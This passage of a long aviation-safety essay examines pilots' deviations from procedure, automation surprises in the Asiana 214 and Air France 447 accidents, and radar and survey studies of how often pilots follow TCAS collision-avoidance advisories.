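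The captain's early start of the power unit is good evidence for Dekker's position, but most of what the crew did was orderly. They kept to their assigned roles, and the first officer already had the checklist out when the captain asked for it. Starting the power unit early also carried little risk, because the captain could have shut it down again. He was more careful about turning back to LaGuardia, which he later described as "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". In simulations, pilots could reach a runway if they turned immediately after the strike. In the one attempt that allowed a realistic 35 seconds to assess the situation, the pilot did not reach a runway.

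The NTSB recommended both better procedures and more practice in judgement. It wanted a checklist for engine failure at low altitude, and guidelines that considered "gates", or conditional instructions such as skipping to a later step below 3,000 feet. It also wanted pilots to practise handling a low-altitude failure. In US Airways' training, both engines had failed at 25,000 feet, and at least one had always restarted.

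The NTSB cites a NASA review of voluntary reports in which crews handled more than 86 percent of emergencies well when a good checklist existed ("textbook" emergencies), but only about 7 percent of the others. This suggests that a suitable checklist can help a lot, although emergencies without one are probably harder anyway, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the gap gives little support to the idea that crews usually improvise well.

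### Swissair 111

On 2 September 1998, the pilots of a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva smelled something unusual in the cockpit. A fire was spreading above the ceiling, and just under 21 minutes later the aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. Dekker uses the accident to show that following procedure and departing from it can both be dangerous. In his account, the first officer wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the smoke checklists. Departing from the checklists might have saved those aboard, but the pilots could not know how serious the fire was or whether a faster landing would work.

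The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* does not support Dekker's claim that the captain put the checklists first. Dekker's source was a newspaper article from January 1999, four years before the report. The pilots decided that the smoke came from the air conditioning, and investigators found no sign that they started any checklist at once. They made an urgent radio call about three and a half minutes after the first smell, and soon afterwards chose to divert to Halifax. Twelve minutes after the smell, one of them mentioned the air conditioning smoke checklist in a remark that he transmitted by mistake.

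A faster diversion would probably not have saved them either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* concludes that the crew could not have landed safely even if they had begun an emergency descent at the time of the radio call. On the theoretical descent profile in the *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, the aircraft would have been about 700 feet above runway level when the flight recorders stopped, and its systems were already failing by then.

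A pilot who tried several diversions in an MD-11 simulator disagreed in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). He argued that the crew would have had time to land if they had known more about the fire and diverted earlier and more aggressively. The two conclusions are partly compatible, because diverting at the first smell instead of at the radio call would have gained up to three and a half minutes. But the crew would have had to treat a faint smell as a fire, and no equipment on the aircraft could detect a fire in that space.

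The accident is therefore weak evidence that rigid compliance kills, but the checklists were still dangerous. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin took 20 to 30 minutes and mentioned landing only in its last item, so a crew following it could have been working through it when the aircraft crashed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report* explains that Swissair had kept a separate checklist for air conditioning smoke because the general one cut power to many systems and made the aircraft harder to fly. Keeping separate checklists was reasonable only if pilots could identify the source of smoke with certainty, and people cannot do that reliably with their senses alone.

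The Flight Safety Foundation's *Timely Detection, Response Improve Outcomes of In-flight Fire Fighting* (2001) reports that, during the investigation, the board called for crews to divert and land without delay. The board was asking for strict compliance with a better rule. Some diversions will turn out to be unnecessary, but the crew can usually cancel one before landing, losing some time and fuel.

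### Which deviations a design should allow

A system that prevented all intentional noncompliance would also prevent some useful improvisation. *Noncompliance and Decision-Making of Airline Pilots* analysed a random sample of 200 reports that crews sent to NASA's reporting system in 2019. It coded whether each departure from procedure was intentional, whether the crew had made a deliberate decision, and whether the crew had adapted its thinking to the situation or relied on routine. Adaptive behaviour was strongly associated with deliberate, intentional departures. Unintentional departures mostly involved neither deliberate decisions nor adaptation.

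The association between "intentional" and "deliberate" is unsurprising because the two terms overlap. Pilots reporting their own conduct also have a reason to present it as well considered. More importantly, an adaptive decision can still be a bad one, and the study does not show that these departures made flights safer. It does suggest that not all intentional noncompliance is laziness, and that suppressing all of it would have drawbacks.

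An organisation can learn from such departures without approving of them. Cord and Powell report that Air Mobility Command used its observers' records of intentional noncompliance to simplify checklists, improve aircraft systems and change procedures. But these changes do not help a crew facing a bad procedure today, so the designer still has to decide what the aircraft will let the crew do.

Blocking a deviation makes sense when nobody could need to deviate and the consequences are hard to reverse. No emergency requires a pilot to take off with the controls locked, so the Gulfstream's throttle interlock was a good idea that failed in execution. By contrast, starting the auxiliary power unit early can help and is easy for the crew to undo, so the system should allow it and make it visible to the other pilot.

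Some irreversible actions, such as dumping fuel or landing on water, are occasionally necessary. Blocking one when it is needed could be fatal. A request for confirmation might catch a mistake, but a designer has to consider whether the crew will have time to answer it.

Whether a crew can undo an action depends on time and altitude as well as the controls. The first officer of flight 1549 could have stopped trying to restart the engines at any moment, but could not recover the 30 to 40 seconds already spent. In one report that Degani and Wiener quote, a first officer selected a descent mode with a target altitude lower than the airline allowed, which left the engines at idle close to the ground. The captain, who had been looking down to change radio frequency, noticed in time to stop the descent and restore the speed. The same correction might have come too late if the aircraft had been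 a few hundred feet lower.

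## Automation surprise and lapses in monitoring

Pilots can also leave a safe path without meaning to break procedure, because they are wrong about what the automation is doing. They can correct the problem only once they notice it, as the captain did after looking up from the radio and seeing that the descent mode was wrong.

### How a surprise develops

An automation surprise usually starts when the automation is in a mode the pilot did not intend. The pilot commands some mode changes, but the system makes others by itself. For example, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. A change can also be a side effect of something the pilot does for another reason. Sometimes the pilot selects the mode on purpose but forgets what it does in that situation.

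The only sign of the mode change in the cockpit is weak, often just a few new letters on the flight mode annunciator. A pilot who misses them keeps predicting the aircraft's behaviour from the wrong mode. Those predictions also affect where the pilot looks, since a pilot who believes the automation is holding the speed has little reason to keep checking it.

The pilot discovers the mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected. That can take a long time, because two modes may produce the same behaviour until conditions change. De Boer and Dekker (2017) point out in *Models of Automation Surprise* that the consequences may already be serious by then.

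### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The captain flying was new to the 777, the pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot observed from the seat behind. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the crew let the aircraft get well above the proper path after a controller told them to hold 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway.

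*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the aircraft was 450 feet too high on the approach when it was a little over 5 miles out. The pilot flying set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they had to go around. He then selected "flight level change" mode, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. But this mode flies towards the selected altitude, which was now above the aircraft, so the nose came up and the thrust levers moved forward.

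The pilot flying noticed this first surprise at once. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control speed. The display showed the change for 10 seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot monitoring was probably busy with the flaps, and the pilot flying had not called out his mode selection, although the airline's procedures required him to.

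The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working". For about 40 seconds nothing he saw contradicted this, because the aircraft was flying faster than its target of 137 knots and an autothrottle that was controlling speed would also have kept the engines at idle. At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly above the path, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required a go-around, but the crew continued the approach, as crews nearly always do in this situation.

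The speed then fell below the target. William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators, estimated that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying at least 24. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports Bramble's explanation that people monitor automated values less as their manual work increases. The pilot flying also missed a physical cue. Because he had not trimmed the aircraft to relieve the load on the control column, he was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force and could hardly feel the small increase as the aircraft slowed.

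When the pilot monitoring said "It's low", the pilot flying apparently thought he meant the flight path and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. The pilot monitoring pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late for a go-around. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

As a safeguard against this kind of error, the autothrottle normally engages by itself if the speed stays below a set minimum for one second. Pilots call this feature "wake-up". It does not work in hold mode, so a single mode change removed both the automatic speed control and the protection against losing it. A separate low-speed alert sounded, but its designers had intended it for cruise, and it did not account for how little height remained or how long idling engines take to produce thrust.

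In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing designed hold mode so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to on older aircraft. Many of the Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know that hold mode could leave the autothrottle dormant. Boeing's manual was unclear about this, and the simulator session on autothrottle wake-up did not demonstrate this exception.

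Asiana told the NTSB that the autothrottle's inconsistent logic had contributed to the accident (AINonline, 2014). The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent as the probable cause, and the automation's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. Cox also thinks the crew had enough time and information to act. The runway was in full view, 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below the target and anyone adding thrust, and normal approach thrust at 500 feet would have brought them in safely.

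Even so, better training alone seems a weak remedy. One Asiana instructor had encountered the exception and warned his students about it, including the accident pilot, who either forgot or never fully understood. If the autothrottle's wake-up function had worked in every mode, it could still have helped him. According to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*, the FAA had urged Boeing in 2011 to make this change on the 787, a newer aircraft. Designers can also use software to search for exceptions like this one before an aircraft flies.

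### How often automation surprises pilots

De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. They estimated that each pilot had about three automation surprises a year, but one serious enough to report only every one to three years. Fewer than 10 percent of surprises led to an undesired aircraft state. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

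The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 of them described an event. One pilot had programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft could have turned back towards the approach's starting point. He understood why, but was still briefly surprised. Only one of the 180 events damaged an aircraft.

The median pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in 110 flights. At that rate, a surprise would put a given pilot in an undesired state on fewer than one flight in 1,000. LOSA observers saw undesired states on about a third of flights, so surprises seem to cause only a small share of them. The true rate of surprises is probably higher than the survey suggests, because pilots forget harmless ones that last a few seconds and cannot report a wrong mode they never discovered.

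### Inattention or misunderstanding?

De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first, from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concerns one person's attention. When automation works well for a long time, the operator trusts it too much, checks it less, and so fails to notice when it goes wrong. The second, from Amy Rankin and colleagues, treats the surprise as a breakdown between the crew and the aircraft. People interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and they are surprised when the evidence no longer fits. Pilots must then form a new understanding, often from unclear displays and while doing other tasks.

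De Boer and Dekker concluded that their data fit the second explanation, for three reasons:

- **Trust.** 59 percent of pilots said the surprise had not reduced their trust in the automation at all, and only 9 percent reported a large reduction. The attention model suggests that even one failure can reduce trust considerably.
- **Discovery.** 89 percent had noticed the problem themselves. An alert had warned 7 percent, and the other pilot had told 5 percent. De Boer and Dekker argue that an overtrusting pilot would more often have needed outside help.
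- **Causes.** Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of events, a wrong manual input in 24 percent and a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19 percent. De Boer and Dekker report too much trust as a cause in only 12 percent.

This is a weak test. The statistical tests on trust and discovery show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither model predicts an even spread. Experienced pilots have also had many earlier surprises, so one more may not change their trust much. The question partly determines the finding on discovery, because a pilot who asks "What is it doing now?" has just noticed something. The finding also doesn't show how long the automation had been in the wrong mode.

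The evidence on causes is weaker still. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret "system malfunction" as a failure to understand the system, because certified aircraft rarely malfunction. That is plausible, but the pilots did not report it. The 12 percent for too much trust is also a share of the 315 causes that pilots named, whereas the 63 percent for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust rises to 21 percent, slightly above lack of knowledge if that figure is also a share of events. People who trust a system too much are also less likely to recognise that they do.

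The two explanations are also compatible. The Asiana pilot did not watch the speed because he misunderstood the autothrottle. A clearer display or simpler logic might have corrected the misunderstanding, and a firm habit of checking the speed might have limited its consequences.

### Do pilots notice mode changes?

Eye-tracking gives better evidence of what pilots watch than pilots' own recollections. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, reports a study in which 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator scenario that included several difficult situations with the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the labels showing the automation's mode. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, or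 to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some looked at the label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

Looking mostly at speed and altitude is reasonable, since these are what ultimately matter. A pilot who watches them closely can catch a mode error from its effects, but only if the effects appear early enough, and at San Francisco they appeared in the last 500 feet.

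Highly reliable automation may make people worse at monitoring it. In a 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two tasks by hand while an automatic system checked for engine faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the system did much better, so the problem seems to come from dividing attention between reliable automation and other work. The volunteers were not airline pilots, and their automation failed far more often than a real autopilot does.

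Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output or actions without checking them. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots for it in *Automation Bias* (1998). In one simulated event, an automatic message falsely indicated an engine fire while the engine's other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who faced the false message shut the engine down, although they had said that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. Many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. Telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no clear difference, but those who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. People show a similar bias towards advice from AI systems.

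### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the work as they can. The operator still has to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

People are poorly suited to monitoring automation and to taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over by hand requires practice, which operators lose when the task is automated. It also requires more skill than usual, because the automation tends to fail when conditions are already abnormal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since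 their operators get the least practice.

The evidence on skill loss supports part of this argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. The pilots could scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight did worse on these mental tasks.

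The Asiana accident fits this pattern. Bramble thinks pilots can lose the mental skills for managing a long descent when they always have electronic guidance, and the guidance at San Francisco was out of service that day. The airline also told its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. But the pilot was new to the 777, so we cannot tell from the accident how much skill he had lost and how much he had never acquired.

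### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. According to the French accident investigation authority's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control software switched to a backup mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

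The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. A brief stall warning sounded within seconds, and a sustained one began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilots never mentioned a stall, and the pilot flying mostly kept the nose up, although recovery required lowering it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

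Bainbridge had described this kind of handover. The automation stopped without warning because its speed readings were wrong, and the crew had to fly with the same unreliable readings. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised recovering from stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the stall warning.

However, the crew's main difficulty was understanding the situation. In the backup mode, the aircraft would have stayed nearly level with almost no pitch inputs from the pilot. The crew received no message that the airspeed was unreliable and had to infer it from a list of other failures. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. A separate altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, making it harder to hear or think about anything else.

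Mode confusion probably made this worse. The flight director disappeared and then returned in a different mode, which commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed these commands, believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude. So besides failing to help the crew, the automation may have misled them after the handover.

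The BEA also studied earlier cases in which crews lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews apparently never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Air France 447's crew was typical in both respects but differed in its large, sustained nose-up input.

According to the BEA, the safety case assumed that pilots would recognise an approaching stall and respond within a few seconds, even though most pilots encounter one only a few times in a career. Assumptions about how pilots would respond also mattered later, in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

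The accident supports Bainbridge's warning about sudden handovers, but it doesn't show that less automation would be safer. Cox cites a 2013 study by a US government and industry group that found automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, even though pilots sometimes relied on them too much. A designer can act on both findings by keeping the automation and assuming the pilot will be a weak backup.

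### How surprise affects a trained response

The BEA attributed the pilot's excessive control inputs partly to the shock of the disconnection. It could not confirm this from the recordings, and it listed other possible reasons for the climb, including turbulence and the pilot's existing plan to climb. Experiments can better isolate the effect of such a shock.

Researchers distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or intense. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues mainly tested the effect of surprise. They put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, shortly after teaching them how to recover. In one run, the pilots knew the stall was coming. In the other, they thought they were about to judge an illusion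 of motion, and had just looked away from the instruments to answer a question. Half had the surprise run first.

| Recovery | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Pushed the nose down first | 16 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 pilots |
| Disengaged the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

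Looking away accounted for some of the extra two seconds, so surprise alone did not double the response time. It explains less of the change in what pilots did once they responded. Extra fear is an unlikely explanation for that change, because their heart rates rose about as much in both runs and their reported anxiety did not differ significantly. The pilots probably had to work out what was happening before they could recall the right procedure. All 20 recovered safely both times, losing about 1,500 feet when they expected the stall and 1,700 when they did not.

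Many pilots also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so a short refresher had not made them proficient. Four in five pilots pushed the nose down first when they expected the stall, but the same group did so less than a third of the time when the stall surprised them. A designer who measured only the expected stall would therefore overestimate how often pilots take this step when surprised.

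Training can help. In a 2018 study, *Startle Effect Management*, the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR taught 40 volunteer KLM pilots a simple technique for recovering their composure after an unexpected event. The pilots became better at gathering information before acting, and classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone. The researchers thought the pilots would need more repetition for the benefit to last. Training also needs variety, because pilots who have practised the same few emergencies in the same order may know what is coming. In another of Casner's experiments, published in 2013, airline pilots responded well to familiar emergencies presented as they were in training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came unannounced.

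## When pilots do not follow collision warnings

Radar can show how thousands of pilots respond to collision warnings on ordinary flights, while simulator studies show how a few respond to a staged emergency. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots an explicit instruction when another aircraft comes too close. The aircraft's transponder reports that instruction to the ground, so researchers can compare it with what the aircraft did next.

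### How TCAS issues an instruction

TCAS works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when normal separation has failed. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, for example, have 30 seconds left.

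The crew usually gets a traffic advisory first, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, gives the usual threshold for a resolution advisory as 25 to 30 seconds before closest approach. Some resolution advisories are preventive and only warn the pilot not to leave the present path. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

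To time these instructions, the designers needed a response model, which describes whether, when and how strongly a pilot will respond. They assumed that every pilot starts the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and accelerates up or down at a quarter of normal gravity. From level flight, it then takes about 3 more seconds to reach the usual required rate of 1,500 feet per minute. With 25 seconds of warning, this pilot climbs or descends about 460 feet by the closest approach. A pilot who starts 5 seconds later moves about 335 feet, and one who ignores the instruction leaves the other crew to provide all the extra separation.

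Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent. The FAA adds that the benefit falls considerably when pilots don't respond as the system's logic assumes.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, its crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the 757's crew received one to descend. The 757's crew followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

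Each crew was following an instruction, but the Tupolev's crew had two that conflicted. Most controllers learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it, so they can unknowingly contradict it. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published that same month by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes another case. A controller busy with a different conflict told a Boeing 737 to descend to avoid another aircraft, and seconds later TCAS instructed the other aircraft to descend as well.

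ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, states that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The US rule leaves pilots more discretion. According to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), US crews may decline an advisory if they think following it would be unsafe, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it.

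### What radar shows about compliance

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours but contained only 1,256 first advisories, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year might go ten years without one. The study examined the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds, since shorter ones may give the pilot no chance to respond. It could not assess 144 of these, preventive advisories whose limits the transponder does not report.

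Michalski and Drozdowski judged the rest in two ways. Their strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after a set time, regardless of its earlier motion. Their adjusted method allows the pilot 5 seconds to react and then requires a quarter-gravity acceleration, so a pilot who is changing vertical speed quickly enough counts as complying before reaching the required speed.

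| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| Too weak | 23.9% | 31.4% |
| No response | No separate category | 8.6% |
| Opposite | 33.7% | 1.0% |
| Excessive | 4.5% | 3.9% |

After 12 seconds, the two methods nearly agree. Pilots had followed 55.1 percent of advisories by the strict method and 53.7 percent by the adjusted one, with another 28.4 percent of responses too weak. The share fell slightly under the adjusted method because more pilots had overshot the required rate, which the study counts as an excessive response.

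Pilots fly a little over half of advisories as the designers assumed, and in most of the others they move the right way but too slowly. However, the radar updates only about every 4 seconds, so an advisory may have begun before the radar recorded it, which would make pilots seem to respond faster than they did. Smoothing in the radar software can make them seem slower by hiding a recent change in vertical speed.

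### Why the methods disagree about opposite responses

Opposite responses are the most dangerous kind, and the strict method counts more than thirty times as many of them as the adjusted method. About 90 percent of those the strict method counts were responses to "level off" advisories, which typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level.

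Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot is instructed to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed takes 5 seconds to react and then spends 3 seconds slowing the climb. At the 8-second check, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method can record this correct response as one in the wrong direction.

Timing supports this explanation. Among advisories to stop climbing, the share of responses that the strict method counted as opposite fell from 42.3 percent at 8 seconds to 22.3 percent at 12 seconds and 13.7 percent at 16 seconds. The international federations of pilots and controllers had called the trend in compliance "alarming" in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, partly because 34 percent of pilots seemed to have manoeuvred the wrong way, but most of those pilots were probably still reducing their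 vertical speed.

The adjusted method may be too lenient, though, because it counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft's vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. If a pilot is descending, is instructed to climb and keeps descending, the method counts this as "no response", even though the aircraft is still going the wrong way.

### Climb and descend advisories

Compliance was much lower when the advisory required a climb or a descent. By the adjusted method, pilots followed about two-thirds of "level off" advisories after 8 seconds, but only 30 percent of climb advisories and 34 percent of descend advisories. Pilots did not respond to about a quarter of the climb and descend advisories.

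Pilots in level flight responded least. Of the 38 who were flying level when instructed to climb or descend, 24 had not measurably responded after 8 seconds and only two were following the advisory. To comply, a pilot in level flight has to leave the altitude that the controller assigned, whereas a pilot who is about to level off anyway loses little. Slow reactions do not explain the missing responses well. Of the 35 climb advisories with no response at 8 seconds, 13 had ended by 12 seconds, and the pilot had still not begun to comply with any of the other 22 at that point. Some newer aircraft avoid this problem by letting the autopilot fly the advisory.

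Aircraft seem to pass closer together when pilots do not respond to an advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at climb and descend advisories in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the seven cases where pilots followed the advisory, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet. In the 26 cases with no response, the average was about 280 feet, and one of the gaps was 24 feet. These samples are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

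Airline pilots followed 59 percent of advisories by the adjusted method, compared with 40 percent for business jet pilots. Some airline crews would not have received these advisories. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4 percent, and on another 0.6 percent it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski think crews had mostly selected that mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the display still shows nearby traffic.

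### What pilots say, and newer data

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises the answers of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries to a 2017 survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA. The pilots reported not following about 15 percent of advisories. The most common reason, at 45 percent, was that they could see the other aircraft.

The survey and the radar study disagree less than their headline figures suggest. By the adjusted method, about 10 percent of pilots did nothing or went the wrong way, which is fairly close to the survey's 15 percent. Another 31 percent responded too weakly, but they probably believed they had followed the advisory. Pilots can report that they decided to ignore an instruction, but they may not know that they climbed at 900 feet per minute when they needed 1,500.

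Public data from 2023 to 2026 give little evidence of whether compliance has improved. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) reports that advisories in Switzerland have been more frequent since 2022 than before, possibly because more aircraft carry active transponders, but it does not report how often pilots followed them. Better figures may come from airlines' flight data, since IATA planned to add the adjusted method to its data-sharing programme in 2025. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) also uses only that method, which it calls "more sophisticated and nuanced".

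### Why pilots may discount an advisory

Many advisories occur when nothing has gone wrong. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) covers 36,689 advisories around five large US urban areas. In 51 percent of them, both aircraft were flying level, about 500 feet apart vertically. That separation is normal and legal in the US between an airliner and a light aircraft flying by visual rules. TCAS can issue an advisory whenever the vertical gap is under 600 feet, so these encounters trigger it by design.

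Other routine advisories happen because TCAS has no information about what the pilots intend. If an aircraft is climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another, the system projects the climb onwards and predicts a conflict, even though the pilot is about to level off. Olszta and Olson attribute about three-quarters of the advisories to normal separation, including encounters like this. The FAA therefore encourages pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 2,000 feet before their assigned altitude. Approaches to parallel runways also cause routine advisories, and accounted for 12 percent of US advisories in an analysis cited by Londner and Moss.

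These figures do not excuse most of the ignored climb and descend advisories. In at least 80 percent of the routine encounters, the advisory required little or no change to the flight path, so pilots could comply by continuing or levelling off as planned. However, pilots who often receive unnecessary warnings may come to doubt the necessary ones. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) blames poor compliance partly on the high rate of false alarms and partly on designers' assumption that all pilots respond identically.

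A pilot who can see the other aircraft has a better reason to disregard an advisory, and the FAA attributes most failures to respond to pilots having the other aircraft in sight or to parallel approaches. But pilots can lose sight of an aircraft, and according to FlightGlobal, the pilots' federation has warned that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the TCAS display. The other crew also cannot know that they have been seen, and may have to manoeuvre harder to make up for the missing response.

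Sightings probably do not explain all the poor compliance. They should be more common at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly. Yet by the strict method, pilots followed only 14 percent of climb advisories above 29,000 feet, about the same as between 3,000 and 10,000 feet. Opposite responses became rarer with altitude, so sightings may explain more of the opposite responses than of the weak ones that dominated higher up.

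### Two changes in version 7.1

European rules required existing airliners to have version 7.1 of the TCAS software by December 2015. This version dealt with two ways in which pilots failed to respond as assumed.

In the earlier version, the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording did not make this clear. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) says that numerous pilots increased their vertical speed instead, and that only chance prevented accidents. The designers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which always calls for a vertical speed of zero. This also simplified the task, because the old advisory could call for any of four speeds. The new advisory has a drawback, since the FAA expected controllers to see more aircraft level off unexpectedly.

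The other change concerned encounters like Überlingen, where one crew follows its advisory and the other climbs or descends in the same direction. The earlier software, version 7.0, could reverse an advisory, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. If both were descending together, the compliant crew could keep receiving the instruction to descend. EUROCONTROL considers this flaw a contributing factor at Überlingen and in a near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001. Version 7.1 detects that the other aircraft is not complying and reverses the compliant crew's advisory, in this case to "Climb, climb NOW".

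With this fix, only one crew has to comply, but its task is harder because it must abandon a manoeuvre it has just begun and respond to the new instruction within 2.5 seconds. The European radar data included only five reversals, too few to estimate a compliance rate. By the strict method, pilots followed two of them, but even a prompt pilot could hardly turn a full descent into a full climb within the 8 seconds that the method allows.

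### Testing the changes in simulation

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared the old and new software on about 8.4 million simulated encounters, which an FAA program had generated to stress-test TCAS. Chludzinski counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest approach.

| Encounter | Near-collisions prevented by version 7.1 | New near-collisions |
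|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores the advisory | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
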